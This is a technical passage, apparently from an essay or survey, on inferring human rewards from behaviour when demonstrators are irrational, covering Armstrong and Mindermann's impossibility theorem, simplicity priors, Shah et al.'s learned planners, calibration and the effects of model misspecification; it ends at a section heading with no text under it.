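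Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner maps that reward function to π. The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores the reward and always returns π does this for every reward function.

The theorem also covers the case where the observer fixes the planner instead. For any policy this planner can produce, some reward leads to it. An observer who assumes the wrong planner may therefore find no contradiction that reveals the mistake. For example, an observer who assumes that Alice plans perfectly can explain her stop at the second donut store by supposing that she prefers this branch to the other.

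More varied demonstrations don't help separate a person's values from their irrationality, because a planner that ignores the reward can reproduce the person's behaviour in every environment. They can settle some other ambiguities, such as whether a vase belongs in the middle of the table or above the cup.

### How much a robot could lose

The ambiguity would matter less if a robot could find a policy that was reasonably good under every possible reward. Suppose it must choose between two options, one worth 1 and the other −1, without knowing which is which. If it picks one, it may get 2 less than the best choice would give. If it tosses a coin, it gets 1 less on average, whichever option is better. That is half the maximum loss, and no strategy guarantees a smaller average loss.

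The same is true for any reward function R and its negative, −R. A policy with an expected return of V under R has a return of −V under −R. If the highest and lowest returns possible under R are V_max and V_min, the policy's regret is V_max − V under R and V − V_min under −R. For every policy, these add up to V_max − V_min, which is the largest regret possible under R. At least one of them is therefore half of that or more.

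Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues had already proved this bound in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) for agents whose reward signal may be wrong in any way. Armstrong and Mindermann apply it to inverse reinforcement learning in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), with the demonstrator's irrationality in place of the faulty signal. A NeurIPS reviewer of an earlier draft saw little new in this step and advised giving more weight to the argument about simplicity.

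The bound is also less alarming than it sounds, because it concerns the worst case over all reward functions, including ones that nobody would take seriously, and doesn't depend on the demonstrator's behaviour. An observer can guard against −R less carefully than against R, but only if they have good reason to think −R very improbable.

### Explanations that fit perfectly and are useless

Simplicity is the obvious candidate. Scientists routinely face many theories that fit the same data, and Occam's razor tells them to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that some very simple pairs of planner and reward fit any policy perfectly and are useless as accounts of what the person wants. In the three-by-three grid, they would have these consequences:

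| Planner | Reward | What a robot maximizing this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows π whatever the reward is | 0 everywhere | Anything, since all routes are equally good |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the demonstrator's action in each state, 0 for any other | Copy the demonstrator, mistakes included |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the demonstrator's action in each state, 0 for any other | Anything except what the demonstrator does |

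Under the anti-greedy explanation, the demonstrator takes the safe route because they dislike every step of it. A robot that accepted this explanation would be as willing to step onto the unsafe tile as to bump into a wall.

Every sensible pair (p, R) of a planner and a reward also has a mirror image (−p, −R), where −p responds to any reward as p would respond to its negative. The two minus signs cancel, so both pairs produce the same behaviour. A special case is the Boltzmann rule, where reversing the signs of both β and the reward weights leaves the behaviour unchanged.

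### Why a simplicity prior does not remove them

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. A simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit in its program.

A program for any compatible pair can be turned into a program for the policy by adding one short instruction that applies the planner to the reward. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. A program for the policy can also be turned into a program for any of the three pairs in the table by adding a few short instructions. The greedy pair needs one instruction to pick the highest-scoring action and another to give a score of 1 to whatever the policy does. All three pairs are therefore close to the minimum complexity.

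The pair that people would consider reasonable, with real human values and biases, might also be close to the minimum. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it isn't, but they call this a conjecture. To illustrate how much this matters with invented numbers, suppose the shortest program for a person's policy has 1,000,000 bits and the greedy pair needs 100 more. If the reasonable pair needs 1,010,000 bits, the simplicity prior favours the greedy pair by a factor of 2^9,900. But if the shortest way to generate the policy is to write down the reasonable pair and apply its planner to its reward, the reasonable pair needs about 1,000,000 bits, and the prior favours it by a factor of about 2^100, or 10³⁰.

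One of several arguments Armstrong and Mindermann give for the conjecture is that human biases are intricate. In an experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and a full account of this bias would have to explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Such intricacy makes the reasonable pair complex, but not necessarily more complex than the policy, which has to include the same odd prices.

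They also argue that even a complete record of behaviour doesn't determine what counts as a mistake. American and Indian participants in one study explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People also disagree about which choices are rational in the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. Specifying what counts as a mistake therefore takes extra information, which makes the program longer. This is the most relevant argument, but it doesn't establish how much longer. Choosing among a million equally complex decompositions takes only 20 bits, fewer than the 100 that the greedy pair needed in the example.

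Philosophers and economists have long tried to derive people's values from their behaviour and have found no simple rule. Armstrong and Mindermann treat this failure as suggestive evidence rather than proof.

The NeurIPS reviewer who questioned the regret bound also thought that an earlier version of this step relied on a strong, unjustified assumption, and that constants in the theorems might be large enough to make the theorems unimpressive. The reviewer later found the authors' explanation of the assumption convincing and raised the paper's score.

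### The choice of programming language

The length of a program depends on the language. One could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the reasonable pair and every other pair takes millions of characters. Switching between any two languages changes complexities by at most a constant, but this constant can be arbitrarily large.

Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their theorems to "reasonable" languages, in which the operations that build the degenerate pairs are short, such as putting a minus sign in front of a planner or picking the action with the highest reward. Ordinary programming languages meet this condition, so the restriction is mild. But the condition contains a constant c, the maximum number of bits the operations may add, and the paper requires only that c be intuitively low.

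The constant matters for the mirror image (−p, −R). If the two minus signs add 10 bits to the description, a strict simplicity prior favours the original pair by about 1,000 to 1, which would be enough for many purposes. But in a language whose built-in search command minimizes instead of maximizing, the mirror image could be shorter, so an observer who relied on simplicity here would be relying on an arbitrary choice of language.

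Other measures of simplicity run into similar trouble:

- Counting running time as well as length doesn't remove the indifferent planner, which takes no longer to run than the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the greedy and anti-greedy pairs survive too if planners may read the program that computes the reward.
- Limiting only the reward's complexity favours the indifferent planner, because its reward is zero.
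- Limiting only the planner's complexity favours the greedy planner.
- Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes all three. It still allows mixtures, such as a person who is indifferent in half of all states and greedy in the rest.

### What this means for marginalizing

An observer who marginalizes over planners needs the likelihood of the policy under each reward:

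P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

The likelihood of a policy π given a reward R is a sum over all planners p. P(π | R, p) is 1 if p turns R into π and 0 otherwise, so the sum equals the total prior probability of the planners that turn R into π. Armstrong and Mindermann remark that the likelihood is undefined without a prior P(p). An observer therefore can't average over the planners a person might have without first assuming how probable each one is.

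A small example has two rewards, liking coffee and disliking it, and two policies, entering the café and walking past. There are then exactly four possible planners:

| Planner | If the person likes coffee | If the person dislikes coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Enters | Walks past |
| Contrary | Walks past | Enters |
| Always enters | Enters | Enters |
| Never enters | Walks past | Walks past |

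Suppose the two rewards start out equally probable and the person enters the café. If each of the four planners has a prior probability of 25%, the probability that the person likes coffee stays at 50%, because two planners predict this visit if the person likes coffee and two predict it if the person doesn't. If the sensible planner has a prior of 70% and the others 10% each, the probability rises to 80%. With priors of 97% and 1% each, it rises to 98%. A hundred further visits would not change these figures, because every pair of planner and reward that is consistent with the first visit also predicts the rest.

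The 50% result holds for any finite number of rewards and policies. If every function from rewards to policies is equally probable, each reward leads to each policy under the same number of planners. The observed policy is then equally likely under every reward, so marginalizing over planners leaves the posterior over rewards equal to the prior, and the observer learns nothing about the reward.

Every method described so far avoids this by giving most planners a probability of zero. Fixing β leaves one planner, and inferring β leaves a family of planners that all choose better actions more often. Allowing for a list of biases adds a few more families. These exclusions are part of P(p), and behaviour alone cannot confirm them.

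The essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this situation with physics. A theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts will never lose probability relative to general relativity. Physicists can ignore the difference because both theories make the same predictions, but someone who wants to act on a person's reward can't, because two rewards that predict the same behaviour may recommend very different actions. A comment on the essay gives the example of a person who drinks coffee and doesn't take heroin. Drinking coffee could be a mistake that hides a wish to stop. Not taking heroin could also be a mistake, since after trying it the person would behave as if they wanted it.

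### Restricted planners and shared judgements

The theorem leaves the planner completely open, so it doesn't apply to real methods of inferring rewards, which consider only restricted families of planners. Armstrong and Mindermann would agree, since they conclude that observers need assumptions about the reward or the planner that observation cannot supply, which they call normative assumptions. Critics who raise this point as an objection disagree with them about how many such assumptions are needed.

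Armstrong debated this with a commenter on *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, a post he first published in 2017. The commenter had used a kitchen knife that morning to make a sandwich instead of stabbing themselves. To the commenter, one such example seemed enough to rule out the reversed and zero rewards, and a modest collection of them might rule out most harmful ones. Armstrong replied that any particular reward is easy to rule out, but that many other wrong rewards simpler than the right one would remain. Excluding them all would amount to specifying the right reward by hand.

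Neither proved their case. The commenter proposed scoring each pair by how well it predicts people's actions and how simple it is, but did not test this. Armstrong's claim about the remaining rewards rests on the unproved conjecture. The number of assumptions needed may also depend on the task. A robot that fetches things from the kitchen can tolerate more errors about a person's values than one that decides where the person should live.

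Another objection is that people infer each other's values all the time and often agree. The people who explained Alice's route to the donut store had no trouble recognizing temptation. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to people too, so people who agree must share assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour alone. If so, researchers could try to find these assumptions and build them into the prior, but shared assumptions can still be wrong. If everyone in a culture mistakes a certain preference for a weakness, an observer who adopts their judgements will make the same mistake.

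### Looking inside the brain

A simplicity prior might work better if the observer applied it to the whole brain. Behaviour comes from a physical mechanism, and if that mechanism contains something like a planner acting on something like a reward, the shortest description of the behaviour might include both. In that case, the prior would favour the reasonable pair in the invented example above.

This possibility remains open, and the conjecture was meant to exclude it. The conjecture requires both that the brain contain values somewhere and that the shortest description divide neatly into a planner and a reward. If that description had twenty interacting parts, someone would still have to decide which of them a helpful robot should serve and which it should correct.

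Armstrong and Mindermann use a game of poker to show what an observer could learn from the mechanism behind a decision. Alice holds a full house and decides to call Bob's bet. She may want his money and think that her cards are probably better. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that his cards are better. The two rewards are exact opposites, yet both explain her decision. If Alice were a computer program, the observer could check whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour.

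That check works only if a variable labelled "probability of winning" represents the probability of winning. Brains have no labels, so the observer would have to work out what each signal means, which again takes assumptions. Even a clearly labelled program may not show what the agent values. In his post, Armstrong describes an agent that starts by pressing button A and changes between A and B each time an outsider presses a switch. The switch may force an agent that values A to press B, like coercive brain surgery. It may free an agent that values B from an obligation to press A. Or it may change which button the agent enjoys. The agent's program is a few lines long and fully known, yet it fits all three descriptions.

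### The easy goal inference problem

Christiano described the difficulty in a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagined an observer who has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and who must find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He called this problem easy because it removes every practical obstacle, but he considered it wide open.

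Christiano also explains why the usual standard in machine learning, that a more accurate model is a better one, doesn't help. A perfectly accurate model of a person predicts all of their mistakes, so a machine that followed it would only imitate the person. To do better than the person, the machine needs a model of their errors, which Christiano calls "the main affair", to determine which parts of the behaviour to discard. Accuracy measures how well errors and values together predict behaviour, so a model can be accurate without separating them correctly.

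He accepts that simple error models are good enough in narrow domains, such as driving, where people behave almost rationally, but he doubts they are good enough for designing a city or running a company. He also doesn't expect a principled theory of the brain to provide the answer. He suggests that if the brain optimizes anything, the best guess is reproductive success, which isn't what people mean by their values.

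### Learning the planner with a neural network

The problem an impossibility theorem describes may rarely arise in practice. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) tested whether this is so by training a neural network to act as the planner while inferring the rewards.

The researchers used random 14 by 14 gridworlds in which seven tiles carried a reward or penalty. They simulated twelve types of demonstrator. Six chose the best action according to their own planning: an optimal planner, a naive hyperbolic discounter, a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a myopic planner, and overconfident and underconfident planners that misjudged how reliably their moves would succeed. The other six planned in the same ways but chose with Boltzmann noise. The researchers used 8,000 demonstrations for each type, and each demonstration was the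 demonstrator's complete policy in one gridworld.

The planner was a value iteration network. Value iteration computes optimal action values by repeatedly applying the Bellman equation. The network has a similar structure but learns the details from data. It takes a map and a reward for each tile and returns a policy. The researchers could calculate how a small change in any reward would alter the policy, so they could adjust the rewards until the network reproduced the demonstrations.

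Shah and colleagues assumed throughout that a demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments, and implemented this by using a single network for all gridworlds. In an interview with Filan (2020), Rohin Shah explained that he could not define "the same way" formally, because one planner can contain a separate rule for every environment. Neural networks tend towards simple functions, so using one network acts as a rough simplicity prior.

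As the theorem suggests, this is not enough, so the researchers added one of two further assumptions. Algorithm 1 assumes the observer knows the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 gridworlds. It trains the planner on these, then holds it fixed while inferring the other 1,000 rewards.

Algorithm 2 has no known rewards and instead assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. It first trains the network to imitate 7,000 simulated optimal policies. It then infers an initial set of rewards from the demonstrations with the network held fixed, before adjusting the network and the rewards together. This last step can move the network away from optimal planning if a biased planner explains the behaviour better.

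### Good predictions from a useless reward

Shah and colleagues planned optimally with each inferred reward and measured how much true reward this earned, as a percentage of the maximum. They also tested how often each model predicted the demonstrator's action in new gridworlds with the same rewards but different walls. The method names below are the column names in their results, and the figures are averages over the twelve demonstrators:

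| Method | What it does | Reward earned | Actions predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint w/o init | Learns planner and rewards together from scratch | 2.6% | 69.1% |
| Joint w/ init | The same, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% | 61.2% |
| Algorithm 1 | Learns the planner from known rewards | 89.5% | 60.0% |
| Boltzmann | Assumes a Boltzmann-rational planner | 79.7% | 59.4% |
| Optimal | Assumes an optimal planner | 67.0% | 58.8% |

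Joint training from scratch predicted people's simulated behaviour best but inferred by far the worst rewards. Gains and penalties in these gridworlds were roughly balanced, so a random reward would earn about zero on average. At 2.6%, the method had therefore learned practically nothing about what the demonstrators wanted.

The 2.6% is the same for all twelve demonstrators, which is odd given how differently they behaved, and the paper doesn't explain it. But the conclusion doesn't depend on that column alone. A variant that also started from scratch but alternated between adjusting the planner and the rewards earned −3.9% on average, and less than zero for every demonstrator. When it started from an optimal planner instead, it earned 85.0%.

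This is probably because an unconstrained network can use the rewards on the map as a code for where the demonstrator goes, in which a high number need not mark a good place. The network learns to interpret this code, so the network and the rewards together predict behaviour well. An optimal planner given the same numbers treats them as actual rewards and goes to the wrong tiles.

An observer who chose between these models by their accuracy on new gridworlds would therefore choose the worst reward. The theorem concerns explanations that fit equally well, but here the useless explanation fitted better. Testing in new environments didn't help, because the network's code worked there too.

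Predictive fit was more informative among the models that began with a plausible planner. Assuming optimality gave the lowest accuracy in the table and the lowest reward apart from training from scratch. Assuming Boltzmann rationality did slightly better on both measures, and the two algorithms that learned the planner did better still. The accuracies differ by only one or two percentage points, so the pattern is loose, but it suggests that fit can help to choose between planners once other assumptions have excluded the senseless ones.

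In this experiment, the assumption that separated values from irrationality was that the network started as an optimal planner. This acts as a prior on planners, but its strength is hard to state because, as Filan pointed out in the interview, it depends on how long training lasts and how large each adjustment is. He suggested penalizing the network for moving away from the optimal planner instead. Shah agreed that this would probably be better and said that starting from the optimum was just the first approach he had tried.

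### What the learned planner gained and lost

Without the final joint training, Algorithm 2 would assume an optimal demonstrator, so the benefit of joint training is the rise from 67.0% to 86.4%. Nearly all of this gain came from the noisy demonstrators. For the six demonstrators without noise, assuming optimality and learning the planner both earned about 87%. For the six with noise, assuming optimality earned 47%, learning the planner earned 86%, and assuming Boltzmann rationality earned 85%.

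Algorithm 2 therefore roughly matched whichever of the two standard assumptions suited the demonstrator better. That is useful to an observer who doesn't know which to choose, but it is little evidence that the method had learned systematic biases. The task may have been too easy to show this. Shah and colleagues suspect that identifying the single best tile was often enough, and that even a biased demonstrator usually reached it eventually.

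Algorithm 1 gives clearer evidence that a network can learn a bias. For noisy naive and sophisticated discounters it earned about 99%, while assuming Boltzmann rationality earned 77% and 75% respectively. But it first had to be trained on thousands of known rewards.

A neural planner is also only an approximation. To measure the cost, Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact planner, based on a smoothed version of value iteration. For optimal demonstrators, the exact planner's inferred rewards earned 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for Algorithm 1 and 88.5% for the column "Joint w/ init". (The paper's text gives 86.2% for Algorithm 2, but in the table this figure belongs to the alternating variant.)

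The exact planner did better than both algorithms for all six demonstrators without noise, even though five of them were biased and it ignored their biases. From such results, Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximate planning far outweighs the benefit of learning the bias. Their own table shows that this depends on how wrong the exact planner is about the demonstrator. With noisy demonstrators, about whom it was badly wrong, it averaged only 48%. Over all twelve demonstrators it averaged 71.9%, well below both algorithms.

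Later work removed most of the loss in performance from approximation but still required assumptions. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) use examples with known rewards to train a network to infer reward directly from behaviour, without learning a planner. On the same gridworld benchmark, this method earned close to the maximum reward for every type of demonstrator and matched or exceeded Algorithm 1 each time. The demonstrations therefore contained enough information, and Algorithm 1 lost some of it by first learning a planner and then working backwards through it.

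Schwarzer and colleagues also prove that, with enough data and a sufficiently flexible network, the method's answer approaches the average reward under the Bayesian posterior. In effect, it marginalizes over demonstrators without explicitly modelling them. The prior over planners comes from the training examples, so new demonstrators must behave like those in the examples, and someone must know what the earlier demonstrators wanted.

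## When averaging over demonstrator models gives calibrated uncertainty

An observer who averages over an explicit family of demonstrators needs a prior that matches the people observed, as did the network that Schwarzer and colleagues trained. With such a prior, the observer's stated probabilities are right on average, even when the observer can't tell values from irrationality by behaviour alone. Otherwise, more data can make the observer more confident without making the conclusion more accurate.

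### Why the coverage is right on average

Imagine a simulation that draws a reward R and demonstrator parameters φ from the observer's prior, and then draws demonstrations D from the demonstrator model. For every possible D, the observer computes the posterior and picks a set of rewards C(D) with a posterior probability of 90%. Over all runs of the simulation, the probability that this set contains the true reward is

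P(R ∈ C(D)) = E[P(R ∈ C(D) | D)] = E[0.9] = 0.9

The first step averages over the demonstrations that might occur. The second step requires the observer's posterior to be the true distribution of R among the runs that produce D, which it is because the simulation and the observer use the same prior and demonstrator model. φ doesn't appear, because marginalizing has averaged over it. The argument holds even with little data, a large family of demonstrators or an unidentifiable reward.

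The 90% is an average over the prior, so coverage can be much lower for particular demonstrators. Suppose a reward weight has a normal prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the demonstrations give an unbiased, normally distributed estimate of it with a standard error of 1. The 90% interval is then half the estimate, plus or minus 1.16. It contains the true weight 98% of the time if that weight is 0, but only 25% of the time if it is 3. Weights near 3 are rare under the prior, so the average is still 90%. But if an observer studies people with unusually strong preferences, the intervals will usually miss the true weight. Coverage can also be low for rare types of demonstrator.

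### Twelve choices of B

Suppose option A is either better than option B by 1 or worse by 1, with equal prior probability, and a demonstrator picks B 12 times out of 12. A careful demonstrator has a β of 5 and picks the better option 99.3% of the time. A contrary demonstrator has a β of −5 and picks the worse option just as reliably. The probability that A is better depends on whether the observer allows for contrary demonstrators:

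| Choices of B in a row | Contrary type excluded | Contrary type given 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 10.5% |
| 12 | less than one in 10²⁶ | 10% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 10% |

**The true demonstrator is in the family and identifiable.** If everyone is careful, the observer who excludes the contrary type is right to become certain that B is better. An observer who is unsure about β and averages over 5 and 0.3 also becomes certain, but more slowly. Here, enough data will correct a poor prior, as long as it gave the truth some probability.

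**The true demonstrator is in the family but not identifiable.** A careful demonstrator for whom B is better behaves exactly like a contrary one for whom A is better, so the data don't change the prior odds of nine to one between these explanations. The observer's 10% probability that A is better is calibrated only if one in ten such demonstrators is contrary. Among 1,000 demonstrators who always pick B, A would then be better for about 100. If three in ten were contrary, A would be better for about 300, and the observer would be overconfident that B is better.

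Watching more people would not reveal what proportion are contrary. A and B are equally likely to be better, so about half of all demonstrators will keep picking A and half will keep picking B, whatever that proportion is.

The limit can also differ from the observer's stated prior. If the observer gives 45% to careful demonstrators, 45% to noisy ones with a β of 0.3, and 10% to contrary ones, twelve choices of B nearly rule out the noisy type. The contrary type then makes up 10 of the remaining 55 percentage points, so the probability that A is better is about 18%.

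**The true demonstrator is outside the family.** If the observer excludes the contrary type and then meets a contrary demonstrator, the calculation is the same as for a careful demonstrator, and the observer wrongly becomes practically certain that B is better. If one demonstrator in ten is contrary, the observer makes this mistake about one time in ten, while putting the chance of error below one in 10²⁶.

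When no pair of reward and demonstrator parameters in the family is right, the posterior concentrates on the pair whose predictions are closest to the true behaviour, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the demonstrator's actual choices, of the natural logarithm of the ratio of each choice's true probability to its predicted probability, measured in nats. For the contrary demonstrator, the closest pair has a divergence of zero, so checking the model's fit would not reveal a problem.

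### Why several wrong models stop hedging

An observer might hope that several imperfect models will compensate for one another's errors. This works only while data are scarce. Each decision multiplies the odds between two models by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the chosen action. On average, the logarithm of the odds grows by the difference between the two divergences, so even a small difference in fit ends up deciding between them. With a gap of 0.05 nats per decision and equal prior odds, the weights change like this:

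| Decisions observed | Typical odds | Weight of the better-fitting model |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | e¹, or 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 60 | e³, or 20 to 1 | 95% |
| 200 | e¹⁰, or 22,000 to 1 | 99.995% |

Suppose a person enters a donut store on 10% of visits. One model, in which the person prefers the café but sometimes gives in to temptation, predicts 30%. Another, in which the person likes donuts but chooses carelessly, predicts 35%. Both are badly wrong, but the temptation model fits better by about 0.05 nats per visit. If the person enters on 20 of 200 visits and the models started out equally likely, the odds are about 28,000 to 1 in favour of the temptation model. Averaging over both models then gives almost the same answer as using the temptation model alone.

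Averaging doesn't split the weight evenly between two equally wrong models either. Suppose a person has no preference and picks A half the time, while one model predicts A 60% of the time and another predicts it 40% of the time. Each choice of A multiplies the odds in favour of the first model by 1.5, and each choice of B divides them by 1.5. A lead of eight choices for either option therefore gives odds of 26 to 1. After 200 choices, chance alone produces a lead at least that large 62% of the time, which leaves the observer more than 95% sure of a preference that the person doesn't have.

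So with enough data, averaging hedges reliably only between models that predict the same behaviour, such as the careful and contrary models, which both explain the twelve choices of B.

### Procrastination and boring tasks

Including an unknown noise level doesn't prevent this kind of error. *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) describes a person who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Doing the work has a utility of −1, and finishing brings a reward that shrinks slightly with each day of delay. A rational person would do the task on the first day or never, but this person waits until the last day.

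Steinhardt and Evans ran joint inference over the reward and the noise level. After the person had put off the task for six days, a model that allowed only for noise gave a very high probability that the person cared too little about the task to do it. When the person then did the task, the estimated reward jumped back to roughly its prior mean, because only a very noisy demonstrator could explain the whole sequence. Under a model that also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, the probability that the person didn't care never became high. An observer who used the noise-only model and stopped after six days would not have discovered the mistake.

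They also show how a model with the wrong reward can predict behavior more accurately than one with the right reward. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes the goal could get all of them right, but small mistakes in its assumptions about how the person plans could push its accuracy below 99%.

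The likelihood has the same weakness. If the enjoyment model gives boring work a probability of 99% every day, it gives the full sequence a probability of 0.99⁹⁹ × 0.01, or about 0.4%. If the goal model gives each day's actual behaviour a probability of 90%, it gives the full sequence 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. The observer would then favour the wrong reward by about 140 to 1. The observer would favour the goal model only if it gave each day's behaviour a probability above about 94.6%.

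A model with the wrong reward will eventually predict badly too. If a shortcut to the goal appears, a model in which the person enjoys studying predicts that they will ignore it. Steinhardt and Evans suggest concentrating on predictions closely tied to the reward. They consider the objection that correct models should predict better in practice, because people who study for a goal study recognizably differently from people who enjoy it. They reply that language models that ignored sentence structure had long predicted words better than models based on it, even though linguistic theory favoured using structure.

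### How much a small modelling error can change the reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a slightly wrong demonstrator model can lead to an inferred reward that is slightly wrong or one that is badly wrong. They measure the model's error by KL divergence, and they study the single reward that makes the demonstrations most probable, not a posterior.

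The negative result applies when actions are continuous, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, there is a demonstrator who differs from the model by as little as desired in every state and under every reward, yet the squared error between their true reward and the inferred one is more than half of the largest possible.

In an example from Hong and colleagues, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and the unknown parameter θ determines whether low or high numbers are better. The observer sees a single action, 1, and infers that θ is near 1. In fact θ is near 0, but the demonstrator enormously overvalues a tiny range of actions around the one observed. This range can be arbitrarily narrow, so the demonstrator hardly differs overall from the observer's model of them. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely, because the bias has to fall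 on exactly the actions the observer sees.

Their positive result assumes strong log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of every choice probability curves downward as the reward parameters change, by at least some constant c. Under this assumption,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The published proof treats one of its terms as a KL divergence although the data come from a different distribution. With unlimited data, however, a shorter argument gives the same bound. Let K(θ) be the average divergence between the demonstrator's true behaviour and the assumed model with parameters θ. The observer's estimate θ̃ minimizes K. As K curves upward by at least c, its value at the true parameters θ* satisfies

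K(θ*) ≥ K(θ̃) + (c/2)‖θ* − θ̃‖²

K(θ̃) can't be negative, so we can drop it and rearrange to get the bound. This version requires log-concavity only for the assumed model, and the observer can check this without knowing how people behave.

The bound limits the squared error, so guaranteeing a tenfold smaller error requires a divergence 100 times smaller. The bound also depends on c. Suppose a demonstrator chooses between two options that differ by one unit of a single feature, whose weight is between −1 and 1. The multiplier 2/c is about 10 if the assumed β is 1, but about 440 if β is 10 and about 800 if β is 0.1. At a β of 10, the demonstrator almost always picks the better option for a wide range of weights, while at 0.1 the choices are close to random for all weights. In both cases the choice probabilities reveal little about the weight, so even a small modelling error can shift the estimate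 a lot.

Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence itself for particular biases. If the demonstrator uses the wrong discount factor, the divergence is at most proportional to the difference between that factor and the correct one, but the constant can make the bound far too large to be useful. With five actions, rewards up to 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.9, the bound is 1,200 nats.

Log-concavity can fail even in a three-by-three grid. Hong and colleagues describe one where moving up from the centre is the best action if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. A single move up then fits both low and high values of θ. An observer who reports only the best estimate may pick the wrong range, while a posterior would at least show both.

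Their experiments support the positive result. In gridworlds with a goal, lava and a nearer but less valuable stopping point, some simulated demonstrators underestimated how often their moves would slip, and others discounted the future too heavily. In Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad, some misjudged the engine's power and others were still learning to play. In both, small divergences led to small errors in the inferred reward.

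The researchers also trained a program to imitate ten human players, who tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. As the researchers shifted the assumed model step by step from near-optimal play towards this imitation, the error in the inferred reward shrank.

The conditions in these tests favoured reward inference. Each test had only one unknown number, either the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad, so an error could not move from one part of the reward to another. The human test also pooled ten people into one policy and improved the model by mixing in the correct answer. Researchers refining a model of human behaviour don't have the correct answer to mix in, and a more realistic model of one bias may still leave out another.

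### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2022) instead assume that the observer knows the demonstrator's exact choice probabilities, as if from unlimited data, and finds a reward that reproduces them under the assumed model. They then ask whether this reward must have the same optimal policies as the true one or, more strictly, rank all policies in the same order.

The answer depends on the assumed model. The third model below, maximum causal entropy, uses soft action values and has an adjustable weight on randomness:

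| Assumed model | Wrong noise level | Different kind of noise, best action still most frequent | Wrong discount factor or transition probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | No guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| Boltzmann-rational | Same ranking of policies | Same optimal policies | No guarantee |
| Maximum causal entropy | Same ranking of policies | No general guarantee | No guarantee |

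The Boltzmann model tolerates the most error in its assumptions about the demonstrator. For example, a demonstrator might take the best action 70% of the time and otherwise choose at random, regardless of how bad the alternatives are. The Boltzmann model assumes that worse actions are chosen less often, so it may rank the inferior policies wrongly. But it always assigns the highest value to the most frequent action, so it still finds the optimal policy. This guarantee doesn't cover demonstrators whose most frequent action is not the best one, such as a contrary person or someone who regularly gives in to temptation.

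Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper shows that optimal policies aren't guaranteed to be similar to the right ones when the discount factor or the transition probabilities are only slightly wrong. In 2022, they had written that the policies would presumably be similar. The 2024 paper measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, for rewards that rank all policies the same way, to 1, for rewards that rank them in opposite order. Most pairs of rewards are close to 0.5, the distance expected between unrelated rewards. Skalse and Abate prove that no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible for any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small.

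In one of their examples, a person can go from the first of three places to the last either directly or with a stop at the second. If the person's discount factor is 0.9, adding 900 to the reward for the step that leads to the stop and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for the step that leaves it doesn't change their behaviour, whatever the original reward was, because 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0. But for a robot that plans with a discount factor of 0.91, the same changes lower the value of the route with the stop by 10, because 900 − 0.91 × 1,000 = −10. If that route was originally better than the direct one by less than 10, the robot will now go directly.

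Wrong transition probabilities cause a similar problem. In another example, a demonstrator walks on a slippery floor, where trying to go right leads right, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each of these three moves. Another gives 3 for the upward diagonal and −1 for the other two. Going right is the best choice under both, but a robot planning as if the floor weren't slippery would go right under the first and left under the second.

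These are worst cases, and the first one needs large added rewards that nearly cancel out. If the added rewards could not exceed 10, the same error of 0.01 in the discount factor would change the route's value by at most 0.1. A prior that makes huge, offsetting rewards improbable therefore removes much of the risk. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards can help, as long as the true reward is still among them. In the extreme case where only one transition has any reward, the discount factor does not affect which policy is best.

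The 2024 paper also shows that no model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward is robust to small changes in the observed behaviour. This doesn't contradict the bound that Hong and colleagues proved, because the two papers measure error in the reward differently. Suppose one reward makes A better than B by 0.01, and another makes B better by 0.01. They produce almost the same behaviour, so a tiny error can make an observer mistake one for the other. Hong and colleagues count this as a small error because the rewards are numerically close, while Skalse and Abate count it as the largest possible error because the rewards rank A and B in opposite orders.

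The appropriate measure depends on what else is at stake. A robot that picks the wrong option loses 0.01, which is negligible if other decisions are worth 10 but is everything there was to gain if this is the only decision that matters to the person. Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting reward, which rarely exists, and leave open whether log-concavity normally holds.

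### Why a wrong β is harmless in theory and harmful in practice

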